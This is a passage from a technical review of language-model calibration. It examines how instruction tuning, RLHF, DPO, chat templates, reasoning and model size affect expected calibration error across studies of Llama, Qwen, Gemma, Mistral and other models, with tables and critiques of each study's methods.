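Zhu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about commercial RLHF than it may appear. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which had already limited the damage to calibration from instruction tuning. GPT-4, not people, ranked the responses used to train the reward model, and the language model's replies were limited to 128 tokens. A developer that trains all of a model's parameters for longer could move it much further from its starting point, much as a smaller β in the formula would.

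Leng and colleagues also measured instruction-tuned models before and after ordinary RLHF. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13, though they describe the result as a decline in calibration. ECE rose in 8 of 12 comparisons for Mistral 7B but only 3 of 12 for Llama 3 8B.

Rising accuracy hides part of RLHF's effect on calibration. On GSM8K, with reasoning before the answer, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after RLHF, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose slightly, from about 0.985 to 0.996, and its ECE improved because it got many more answers right.

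Other evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. That is instruction tuning, yet Vicuna's ECE was 0.142. However, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that a version of Mistral 7B with instruction tuning alone was better calibrated than one that also had DPO.

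The studies therefore don't support blaming RLHF alone. Instruction tuning can harm calibration when it trains the model repeatedly on narrow data, and preference training can harm it when it pushes the model far towards the outputs that earn the most reward. Results for the finished models from Anthropic and OpenAI reflect the combined effect of their developers' methods. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of each stage separately, in one small model with light RLHF.

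### How tuning can distort a size trend

If developers tune only some sizes, a comparison by size also measures the effect of tuning. In the invented model family below, ECE falls as size increases, and tuning any model raises its ECE by 0.10.

| Parameters | ECE, all base | ECE, all tuned | ECE, only the largest tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
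| 100 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Larger models are better calibrated in both consistent comparisons. In the last column, the largest model appears to be the worst calibrated, even though its size improved its calibration. If only the smallest model were tuned, the benefit of size would instead look much larger than it is.

Tuning may affect calibration more than an increase in model size does. GPT-4's ECE rose by 0.067 after tuning. Going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters lowered the ECE of T5 and UnifiedQA by 0.013 to 0.047 in tests by Jiang and colleagues, who also scored all the candidate answers. The comparison is rough because the tests were different.

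*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, and the two models may also differ in training data and tuning.

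If tuning pushes every model's confidence close to 1, ECE nearly equals the error rate. Even among tuned models, then, a fall in ECE with size may show only that the larger models make fewer mistakes.

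## Base and tuned versions of the same open models, compared in 2026

To separate the effect of size from that of tuning, researchers need base and tuned versions of the same models in more than one size. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They used MMLU questions with lettered options and no solved examples, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the four letters.

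Each tuned model was tested twice, with and without its chat template. The template marks where each turn of a conversation begins and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Without the template, the tuned model got the same kind of plain text as the base model. With it, the question was in the user's turn, and the assistant's turn began with "Answer:". Earlier studies had used tuned models only in the chat format, so their results couldn't show whether the training or the format had harmed calibration.

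The table gives the ECE of the smaller model, then that of the larger one.

| Family and sizes (parameters) | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 0.066 → 0.057 | 0.118 → 0.080 | 0.167 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 and 30 billion | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.240 → 0.113 | 0.242 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 billion | 0.062 → 0.103 | 0.384 → 0.223 | 0.421 → 0.245 |
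| Average | 0.057 → 0.067 | 0.247 → 0.139 | 0.277 → 0.164 |

Tuning raised ECE in all six models. In every family, the larger tuned model had lower ECE than the smaller one, with or without the template. Among the base models, average ECE rose slightly with size, but only because of Gemma. In the other two families it fell by less than 0.01.

Mixing base and tuned models could make larger models look either better or worse calibrated than smaller ones. The base Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had less than half the ECE of the tuned Llama model with 70 billion. Comparing the three smaller base models with the three larger tuned ones would make ECE appear to rise with size, from 0.057 to 0.164. Comparing the smaller tuned models with the larger base ones would make it appear to fall, from 0.277 to 0.067.

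### How far the figures can be trusted

The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, in ten bins of equal width, but its figures fit scores calculated from the chosen option alone. With the template, the tuned 4 billion parameter Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.421 and a Brier score of 0.416. A model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would score 0.42 on both measures if only the chosen option counted, and 0.21 if all four did. If all four options counted, no model with that accuracy could have a Brier score above about 0.32.

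The test also seems to have been small. Of the 18 accuracy figures in the paper, 15 are multiples of 1/285, which would fit a test of five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence scores were spread evenly over the seven bins from 0.3 upwards, each bin would hold about 41 answers, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05.

Five of the six base models had an ECE between 0.040 and 0.066. These five may all have been close to perfectly calibrated, so the differences between them mean little. The larger Gemma model's ECE of 0.103 is probably too high to be due to chance alone. Most of the increases after tuning are also too large to be due to chance.

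### Why ECE fell with size in the tuned models

The larger tuned models made fewer mistakes, which lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. The next table compares each tuned model's ECE with its error rate, both measured with the template.

| Tuned model | Error rate | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.9% | 0.167 | 54% |
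| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 20.7% | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.0% | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 16.8% | 0.137 | 82% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 41.9% | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25.5% | 0.245 | 96% |

Within each family, ECE fell roughly in proportion to the error rate. Both Gemma models were almost certain of nearly every answer, so their ECE was close to their error rate. If the Qwen models were overconfident throughout, both had an average confidence of about 0.97, even though the larger model's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher. Higher accuracy therefore explains most of the improvement in ECE with size among the tuned models.

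### What the Brier score adds

The base models' Brier scores improved with size in all three families, from 0.171 to 0.123 for Llama, 0.171 to 0.114 for Qwen and 0.197 to 0.142 for Gemma. However, the larger base models had slightly worse average ECE.

Accuracy also rose in all three families, which lowers the Brier score too. A fairer comparison is between each model's score and a baseline of a(1 − a), the score it would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, a. The smaller Llama base model was right 62.8% of the time, so its baseline is 0.234, and its actual score was 27% lower. The larger Llama's score was 36% below its baseline. Between the smaller and larger models, this gap grew from 22% to 25% for Qwen and from 21% to 28% for Gemma.

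The larger base models therefore seem somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even after accounting for accuracy. With so few questions, the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. This comparison also assumes that the paper scored only the chosen option.

Tuning made this kind of information much less useful. With the template, both Qwen models and both Gemma models had worse Brier scores than if each had given every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy. The difference was small for the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.143 against 0.140.

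### Larger tests of the same question

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) examines how to handle the space after "Answer:" in the prompt. A researcher can include the space in the prompt and read the probability of "A", or leave it out and read the probability of a single token consisting of a space and "A". The study used all 14,042 MMLU test questions, so chance had little effect on the results. The table shows ECE with both methods, again from the smaller model to the larger.

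| Models | Space in the prompt | Space in the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base, 8 and 70 billion | 0.026 → 0.015 | 0.005 → 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 tuned, 8 and 70 billion | 0.042 → 0.039 | 0.038 → 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 base, 4 and 12 billion | 0.074 → 0.022 | 0.017 → 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 and 72 billion | 0.029 → 0.011 | 0.031 → 0.007 |

In the Gemma and Qwen base models, ECE fell with size whichever method the researchers used. In Llama, both before and after tuning, the direction of the trend depended on whether a space was included in the answer token. When it was included, all the base models were very well calibrated, so there was little room for improvement with size.

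The larger tuned Llama model was not clearly better calibrated here, although it was about 14 points more accurate. This conflicts with the 2026 result, in which ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.109. The prompts also differed. The 2025 version told tuned models to reply with only the letter after "Answer:".

The two papers may also have scored ECE differently. The tuned 4 billion parameter Gemma model had an ECE of 0.20 in the 2025 paper and 0.42 in the 2026 paper, with almost the same accuracy. Scoring all four options, instead of only the chosen one, would produce the lower figure for a model that is always certain. However, *Mind the Gap* gives a formula for the chosen option only, so the two papers' descriptions of their scoring may be reversed. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

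ECE does not always fall with size in tuned models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports ECE on TruthfulQA before any correction. For tuned Qwen2.5, it was 0.299 with 7 billion parameters, 0.472 with 14 billion, 0.310 with 32 billion and 0.462 with 72 billion. For tuned Llama 3, it rose from 0.376 with 8 billion to 0.425 with 70 billion. But in *Mind the Gap*, the ECE of tuned Llama 3.1 on lettered TruthfulQA questions was far lower and fell with size, from 0.087 to 0.026 with the space in the prompt. The Llama versions differ slightly, but a gap this large suggests that the testing method matters more.

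### Whether the sizes are comparable

The larger Qwen3 model in the 2026 comparison has more parameters than the smaller one but uses fewer on each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists only one model with 30 billion parameters, a sparse one that sends each token through 8 of 128 experts. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), it has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion on each token. The smaller model is dense and uses all 4 billion.

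The order of the two Qwen models reverses if size is measured by the number of parameters in use. ECE then rises with size, from 0.040 to 0.043 before tuning and from 0.137 to 0.242 after tuning with the template. Total parameter count is still a meaningful measure, since the sparse model, which has more of them, was much more accurate. But this pair can't show how calibration changes when a developer enlarges a model without changing its design.

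Google trained the 27 billion parameter Gemma model on 14 trillion tokens and the 4 billion parameter one on 4 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Both learned through distillation, in which a model is trained to match the probabilities of another model, the teacher. The usual argument that base models are calibrated assumes they learn from the text itself, whereas a distilled model could pick up errors from a badly calibrated teacher. That might help explain the larger model's high ECE, but nobody has tested it, and the 4 and 12 billion parameter models were well calibrated in *Mind the Gap*.

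Only the Llama pair has neither the sparse design nor the unequal amounts of training text. The 2026 results cover two sizes per family, and the main table uses one benchmark, so they can't show whether a trend is steady or where it might stop.

### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131, and adding the chat template raised it by a further 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template made models more confident because it presented an answer as the model's own.

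To test this, they gave each tuned model a question and an answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn, averaged over the six models.

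| Source of confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence increases of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. The pattern also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options. Models that were mainly deferring to the user would show the opposite pattern.

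The researchers call this an ownership bias, but on MMLU they put every option in the assistant's turn, including obviously wrong ones, so most of the answers were not ones the model would have chosen. The experiment shows that an answer's position in the conversation raises confidence, which may not be the same as overconfidence in answers the model has worked out itself. When the researchers asked for a percentage or a phrase, they also changed the wording from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the difference.

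Size had no consistent effect on the bias. With P(True), the increase in confidence was smaller in the larger model of each family. In Gemma, for example, it fell from 0.312 in the smaller model to 0.158 in the larger one. With stated percentages, the increase was much greater in the larger Qwen and Gemma models than in the smaller ones.

Moving the answer to the user's turn is an easy partial remedy. It lowered the tuned models' average ECE for P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, still above the base models' average of 0.096.

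### A study in which tuning sometimes helped

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) got more mixed results in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. They tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters and measured calibration on 500 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset. For each request, the model had to write one of 60 labels, such as "alarm query". Its confidence was the probability of the whole text it wrote. Eight base models had a tuned version for comparison.

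| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Brier score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 23.4% → 34.2% | 0.074 → 0.124 | 0.148 → 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 49.6% → 58.0% | 0.098 → 0.207 | 0.189 → 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 62.2% → 65.0% | 0.220 → 0.085 | 0.228 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.4% → 62.4% | 0.173 → 0.066 | 0.153 → 0.160 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8% → 29.6% | 0.157 → 0.179 | 0.153 → 0.218 |
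| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60.4% → 43.8% | 0.380 → 0.448 | 0.324 → 0.370 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.8% → 64.2% | 0.396 → 0.329 | 0.316 → 0.305 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 65.0% → 62.2% | 0.171 → 0.249 | 0.188 → 0.251 |

Tuning raised ECE in five of the eight pairs and lowered it in three, and average ECE hardly changed. The Brier score got worse in six pairs, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose ECE fell by more than half.

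ECE generally rose with size in the base models, from 0.074 to 0.173 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.157 to 0.396 in Llama. The smallest base models had lower ECE partly because they were usually wrong and had little confidence, a problem that Ganesh and colleagues warn about. In the tuned Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, ECE was lower at 3 and 7 billion parameters than at the two smaller sizes.

Differences between the models can't fully explain the disagreement with the MMLU results, because Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. Tuning raised its ECE on MMLU, even without the chat template, but lowered it on MASSIVE.

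One possible reason is how confidence was measured. The probability of a written label is low if the model divides its probability among several wordings, as in BIG-bench's default format. The base Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 31.2% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.312. Its ECE was 0.396, so part of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence, as with some of HELM's models. Because tuning concentrates probability on fewer outputs, it could correct an underconfident model but make a calibrated one overconfident. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and tuning adds 0.2 to its confidence. Its ECE falls from 0.20 to zero if its confidence was 0.5 on written labels, but rises from zero to 0.20 if its confidence was 0.7 on letters.

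Lower accuracy may also have improved ECE. If the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were underconfident throughout, their drops in accuracy after tuning would account for about two thirds of their improvements in ECE. Tuning most clearly helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which improved in accuracy, ECE and Brier score.

The effect of tuning on calibration also depends on the task and the model family, even when the measure stays the same. In *Mind the Gap*, which always used the probabilities of letters, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was worse calibrated than its base version on MMLU but better on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. With the space in the answer token, the tuned model's ECE on ARC-Easy was 0.002, compared with 0.019 for the base version. The tuned 70 billion parameter model had a lower ECE than its base version on four of the five datasets other than MMLU,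 but tuned Mistral 7B was worse than its base version on all five.

With P(True) and no template, all six tuned models in the 2026 comparison still had a higher ECE on MMLU than their base versions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference when models stated their confidence on eight classification tasks, with an average ECE of 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models. None of these studies measured the probability of written answers on MMLU or of letters on MASSIVE, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the free-text measure.

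## Confidence measured by sampling short answers, 2025

Most tests of calibration use multiple-choice questions, but people usually ask chatbots open questions and get whole sentences in reply. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested calibration on open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025). They found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and that model size made no significant difference to calibration.

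### How repeated answers become a confidence score

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
2. The researchers group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. They take the answer in the largest group as the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 as its confidence.
4. They check whether that answer is right, repeat the process for up to 10,000 questions, and compare confidence with accuracy.

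Suppose researchers ask a model for the capital of France 50 times, and it replies "Paris" 17 times, "It's Paris" 15 times and "Rome" 18 times. The first two replies mean the same thing, so the model's answer is Paris, with a confidence of 32/50, or 0.64. If the researchers had grouped only identical replies, the answer would have been Rome, with a confidence of 0.36. A calibrated model would be right on about 64% of the questions where its confidence is near 0.64.

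For short answers to maths problems, simple text processing is enough to group the replies. For full sentences, the team used another model, the tuned 14 billion parameter Qwen3, to extract the short answer. On factual questions, this model also judged whether two answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", meant the same thing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that grouping by meaning can introduce errors. If the model failed to match "Paris" with "It's Paris", both the answer and the confidence in the example above would change.

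Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over nearby confidence levels instead of using separate bins. They set it to behave much like ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

Sampling has a bias of its own. If the same replies determine both the largest group and its share, the share tends to be too high. For example, if a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the larger group will have an average share of 0.62 in 10 replies and 0.56 in 50. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias and avoids it by choosing the answer from one set of replies and measuring its share in another. The bias is largest when the top two answers are almost equally likely, which probably happens more often in small models. It would therefore tend to make small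 models look more overconfident, so it is unlikely to explain why they looked well calibrated in the Apple study.

The wording of the question can also affect the score. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases. It reports that paraphrasing gave a better measure of uncertainty, but it judged this by AUROC, which doesn't test calibration.

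### What the Apple study tested and found

The study covered base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, most of them with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. There were more than 650 tests, using four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains school maths problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level maths problems
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions
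- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models.

The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the two maths datasets only, after step-by-step reasoning. Every prompt included five solved examples in the required style.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering were also poorly calibrated.

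The appendices give results for individual models. The table shows the calibration error of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Parameters | Base, one word | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, one word | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
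| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

In the first two columns, the errors are all small and don't consistently rise or fall with size. With 10,000 questions and ten ordinary bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.01, so larger models could not have done much better. Among the tuned models that reasoned before answering, error rose with size, but this result comes from only one family on one dataset.

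The errors of about 0.95 for one-word answers from tuned models are suspiciously high. A model can only have an error that large if it is almost always certain and almost always wrong. Some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned even when the prompt asked for one word, so the researchers discarded maths replies to that prompt if they were longer than 15 characters. This filter or the processing of the remaining replies may have contributed to the high errors.

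To look at scale more broadly, Nakkiran and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. Accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated among base models that answered directly. They also had little relation among overconfident models, except that a model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers.

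As in the earlier tests, a small model can have a low calibration error because it is usually wrong and its confidence is low. If it gives 50 different wrong answers to a hard question, its confidence is 0.02.

### Why predicting the next token could calibrate whole answers

Base training rewards accurate probabilities for individual tokens, so it isn't obvious that the probabilities of whole answers should be calibrated too. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a badly calibrated model could reduce its training penalty with a simple adjustment, and that training should already have made any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

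Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting all other answers together, its average penalty is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696.

If the model lowered the probability of its top answer to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. It could do this by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The same adjustment could be applied to every question on which the model's confidence is 70%, without identifying which ones it gets wrong.

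Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its average penalty. The adjustment can depend only on the model's confidence.

The claim that training finds every easily learned adjustment is an assumption, though earlier theoretical work proved a weaker version of it. The assumption is more plausible for questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not necessarily expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions invite common misconceptions.

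There is a further difficulty, because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change the probability of "It's" before it has written the name of a city. The required change is

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (k − 1) × g),

where k is the multiplier for the top answer and g is the probability that the reply will end up giving that answer if this token comes next. With k at 0.64, a first token of "Paris" has a g of 1, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" has a g of 0 and is multiplied by 1. If half of the replies that begin with "It's" go on to name Paris, "It's" is multiplied by 0.82. The model then rescales the results to sum to 1.

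Nakkiran and colleagues prove that making this adjustment takes little extra computation if the model already has a good estimate of g at each step. They do not prove that training will find the adjustment. Their full explanation is therefore a conjecture, with one of its three steps proved and the other two partly proved.

According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each possible answer. Researchers can test this condition without knowing the right answers. To do so, the team used LoRA to train five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the answers that the original models would give on GSM8K. Models that learned to do this well also had low calibration error. Only the models that reasoned first and the 0.5 billion parameter model when it answered in sentences predicted poorly,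 and they also had high calibration error. Size may therefore matter when a model is too small to predict its own answers.

The theory could also explain why image classifiers can become overconfident. Their developers often watch the error rate and may keep training while the penalty on new images gets worse, whereas developers of language models watch the penalty on new text and stop training before it rises. This explanation fits the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in larger image classifiers.

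### Why reasoning changes the result

When a model works through a hard maths problem, it usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the working, so the condition for calibration fails. The model may solve more problems this way, but the theory doesn't imply that its answers will remain calibrated.

On GSM8K, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes. The right answer is the most common one, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.60. If this happened on every question, the model would have an accuracy of 100% and a calibration error of 0.40.

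Part of this underconfidence comes from how the study defines accuracy. In the example, 0.60 is exactly the probability that a single solution is right, so it would not mislead someone who asks the model once. It is too low only as an estimate of the probability that the most common answer is right.

Tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. Zhang and colleagues had found high calibration error in LLaMA models that explained their answers to multiple-choice questions, but they measured confidence after a single explanation, whereas sampling 50 explanations can reveal disagreement among them.

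Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* that having models explain their reasoning before answering improved calibration when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. Calibration also improved with model size and the number of samples. The findings on reasoning and size conflict with the Apple results. One possible reason is that reasoning improves accuracy, which lowers the calibration error of an overconfident model but can raise that of an underconfident one. The Apple study is therefore good evidence that reasoning can harm calibration, but not that it always does.

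### Three versions of Mistral 7B

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

We would expect this from the theory, because instruction tuning normally keeps the −log p penalty used in base training, while DPO replaces it with a different objective.

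All three models have the same size and base training, so neither can explain the difference. However, the DPO stage also used different data, and the comparison covers only one set of models, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the DPO objective itself. It also doesn't show that instruction tuning is always safe. Zhu and colleagues found that repeated training on a small instruction set harmed calibration, though they expected larger and more varied sets to do less harm.

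The preprint's abstract attributes the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, whereas the ICLR 2026 abstract refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The Mistral results support the narrower claim that preference training with DPO harmed calibration more than instruction tuning alone. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a different reward for reinforcement learning, one that depends on both whether an answer is correct and how often the model's other sampled answers agree with it.

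### Why Anthropic's models showed a size trend

Anthropic's base models became better calibrated as they grew, while Apple's tests found no such trend. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities of lettered options, which avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in several ways. For open questions, grouping sampled answers by meaning largely removes this problem.

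Lettered questions may also be harder for small models for reasons that have little to do with factual knowledge. A small model might give "Paris" a well-calibrated probability when it writes its own answer, but be less reliable at matching Paris to the letter B. If larger models match answers to letters more reliably, calibration on lettered questions will improve with size even if calibration on open questions doesn't.

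Results for more recent models fit this explanation. In *Mind the Gap*, the ECE of the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models fell as size increased on MMLU questions with lettered answer choices. Apple tested the same base models on open questions and found no significant effect of size. But the two studies used different questions as well as different sources of confidence, and Apple did not use MMLU.

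An earlier study of Google's PaLM family also found that size made little difference when confidence came from sampled answers. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, took the model's answer at a temperature of zero, which always selects the most probable token, and counted how many of 10 further samples matched it. The table compares this measure with two other sources of confidence. The Natural Questions column covers only questions that human annotators had marked as unambiguous.

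| Source of confidence in PaLM's answers | ECE, Natural Questions | ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.141 | 0.205 |
| P(True) | 0.242 | 0.199 |
| Share of matching samples | 0.103 | 0.052 |

Cole and colleagues report that smaller versions of PaLM were much less accurate but that calibration stayed "roughly constant", so the lack of a size trend is not unique to recent models. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repeated answers agree more often than at Apple's temperature of 1.

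Training data could still explain some of the difference. Anthropic trained each of its models on 850 billion tokens, while Google trained the 4 billion parameter Gemma 3 on 4 trillion. If more data improves calibration, recent small models could have caught up with larger ones. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration generally improved during base training. But Anthropic's smallest model, with 800 million parameters, had more than 1,000 training tokens per parameter, about as many as the Gemma model. So the amount of data relative to size can't explain why one looked worse calibrated than the other, although the total amount or quality of the data might.

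The tasks may matter too. BIG-bench contains many unusual tasks that may not resemble anything in a small model's training text, whereas Apple used only maths problems and factual questions. According to Apple's theory, calibration is most likely to fail on unfamiliar tasks. Larger models might be familiar with more of the tasks in BIG-bench, so calibration would improve with size there but not on ordinary trivia.

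Larger tuned models can still be better calibrated when confidence is measured by sampling answers. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA and asked OpenAI's models each of its questions 100 times. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini. In o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy.

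GPT-4o's higher accuracy could explain much of the difference between these models, since it answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini only 8.6%. Wei and colleagues also kept only questions on which at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong, which makes similar models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

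## Longer answers and generated text, 2023 and 2025

The open questions in the sampling tests had short final answers. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) compared models on answers ranging from a few words to a paragraph. In its tests, larger models in the LLaMA families were generally better calibrated on short answers, but not reliably on longer ones.

LitCab is a correction method that adds a small layer to adjust a model's output probabilities. It lowered the average ECE of Llama 2 7B from 0.137 to 0.093. The comparison by size uses the models without this correction.

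### How the LitCab study scored answers

The study used eight tests. Three have answers of about two tokens, two have one-sentence answers, and three require answers that make several claims, such as a short biography. All the models except Vicuna 13B were base models.

For phrases and sentences, confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer meant the same as a reference answer. A paragraph can mix true and false claims, so Liu and colleagues scored each claim separately:

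1. GPT-3.5 splits the paragraph into individual claims.
2. GPT-3.5 finds the words in the paragraph that express each claim.
3. The geometric mean of those words' token probabilities becomes the confidence in the claim.
4. GPT-4 decides whether passages from Wikipedia support the claim.

The exception was QAMPARI, a set of questions with several right answers each, where the researchers compared the model's answers with a list.

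The geometric mean of the token probabilities can be high even when the model is unsure of the most important word. Suppose a model writes a six-token claim about where someone was born, giving the town a probability of 0.2 and each of the other five tokens 0.95. Its confidence in the claim, measured by the geometric mean, is 0.73, but it would have been 0.2 if the prompt had asked only for the town.

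### Results by size and length

The table shows ECE, which the study calculated with ten equal-width bins. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has no paragraph results because the prompts were too long for it.

| Test | GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion | LLaMA, 30 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (phrases) | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.139 |
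| SciQ (phrases) | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| TriviaQA (phrases) | 0.063 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| TruthfulQA (sentences) | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| WikiQA (sentences) | 0.063 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| BioGen (biographies) | – | 0.143 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| WikiGen (encyclopedia paragraphs) | – | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.045 | 0.048 |
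| QAMPARI (lists of answers) | – | 0.257 | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.290 | 0.323 |

On the three phrase tests, LLaMA's average ECE fell from 0.136 to 0.124 to 0.109 as size increased, and Llama 2's fell from 0.126 to 0.109. But there were exceptions, such as on Natural Questions, where the 30 billion parameter LLaMA had a higher ECE than either smaller version.

On longer answers, calibration showed no consistent trend with model size. In the first LLaMA family, ECE fell with size on biographies but rose on encyclopedia paragraphs. In the Llama 2 family, calibration clearly improved with size on biographies and got worse on QAMPARI. The small improvement on WikiQA is weak evidence, because that test has only about 300 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.06 on it by chance.

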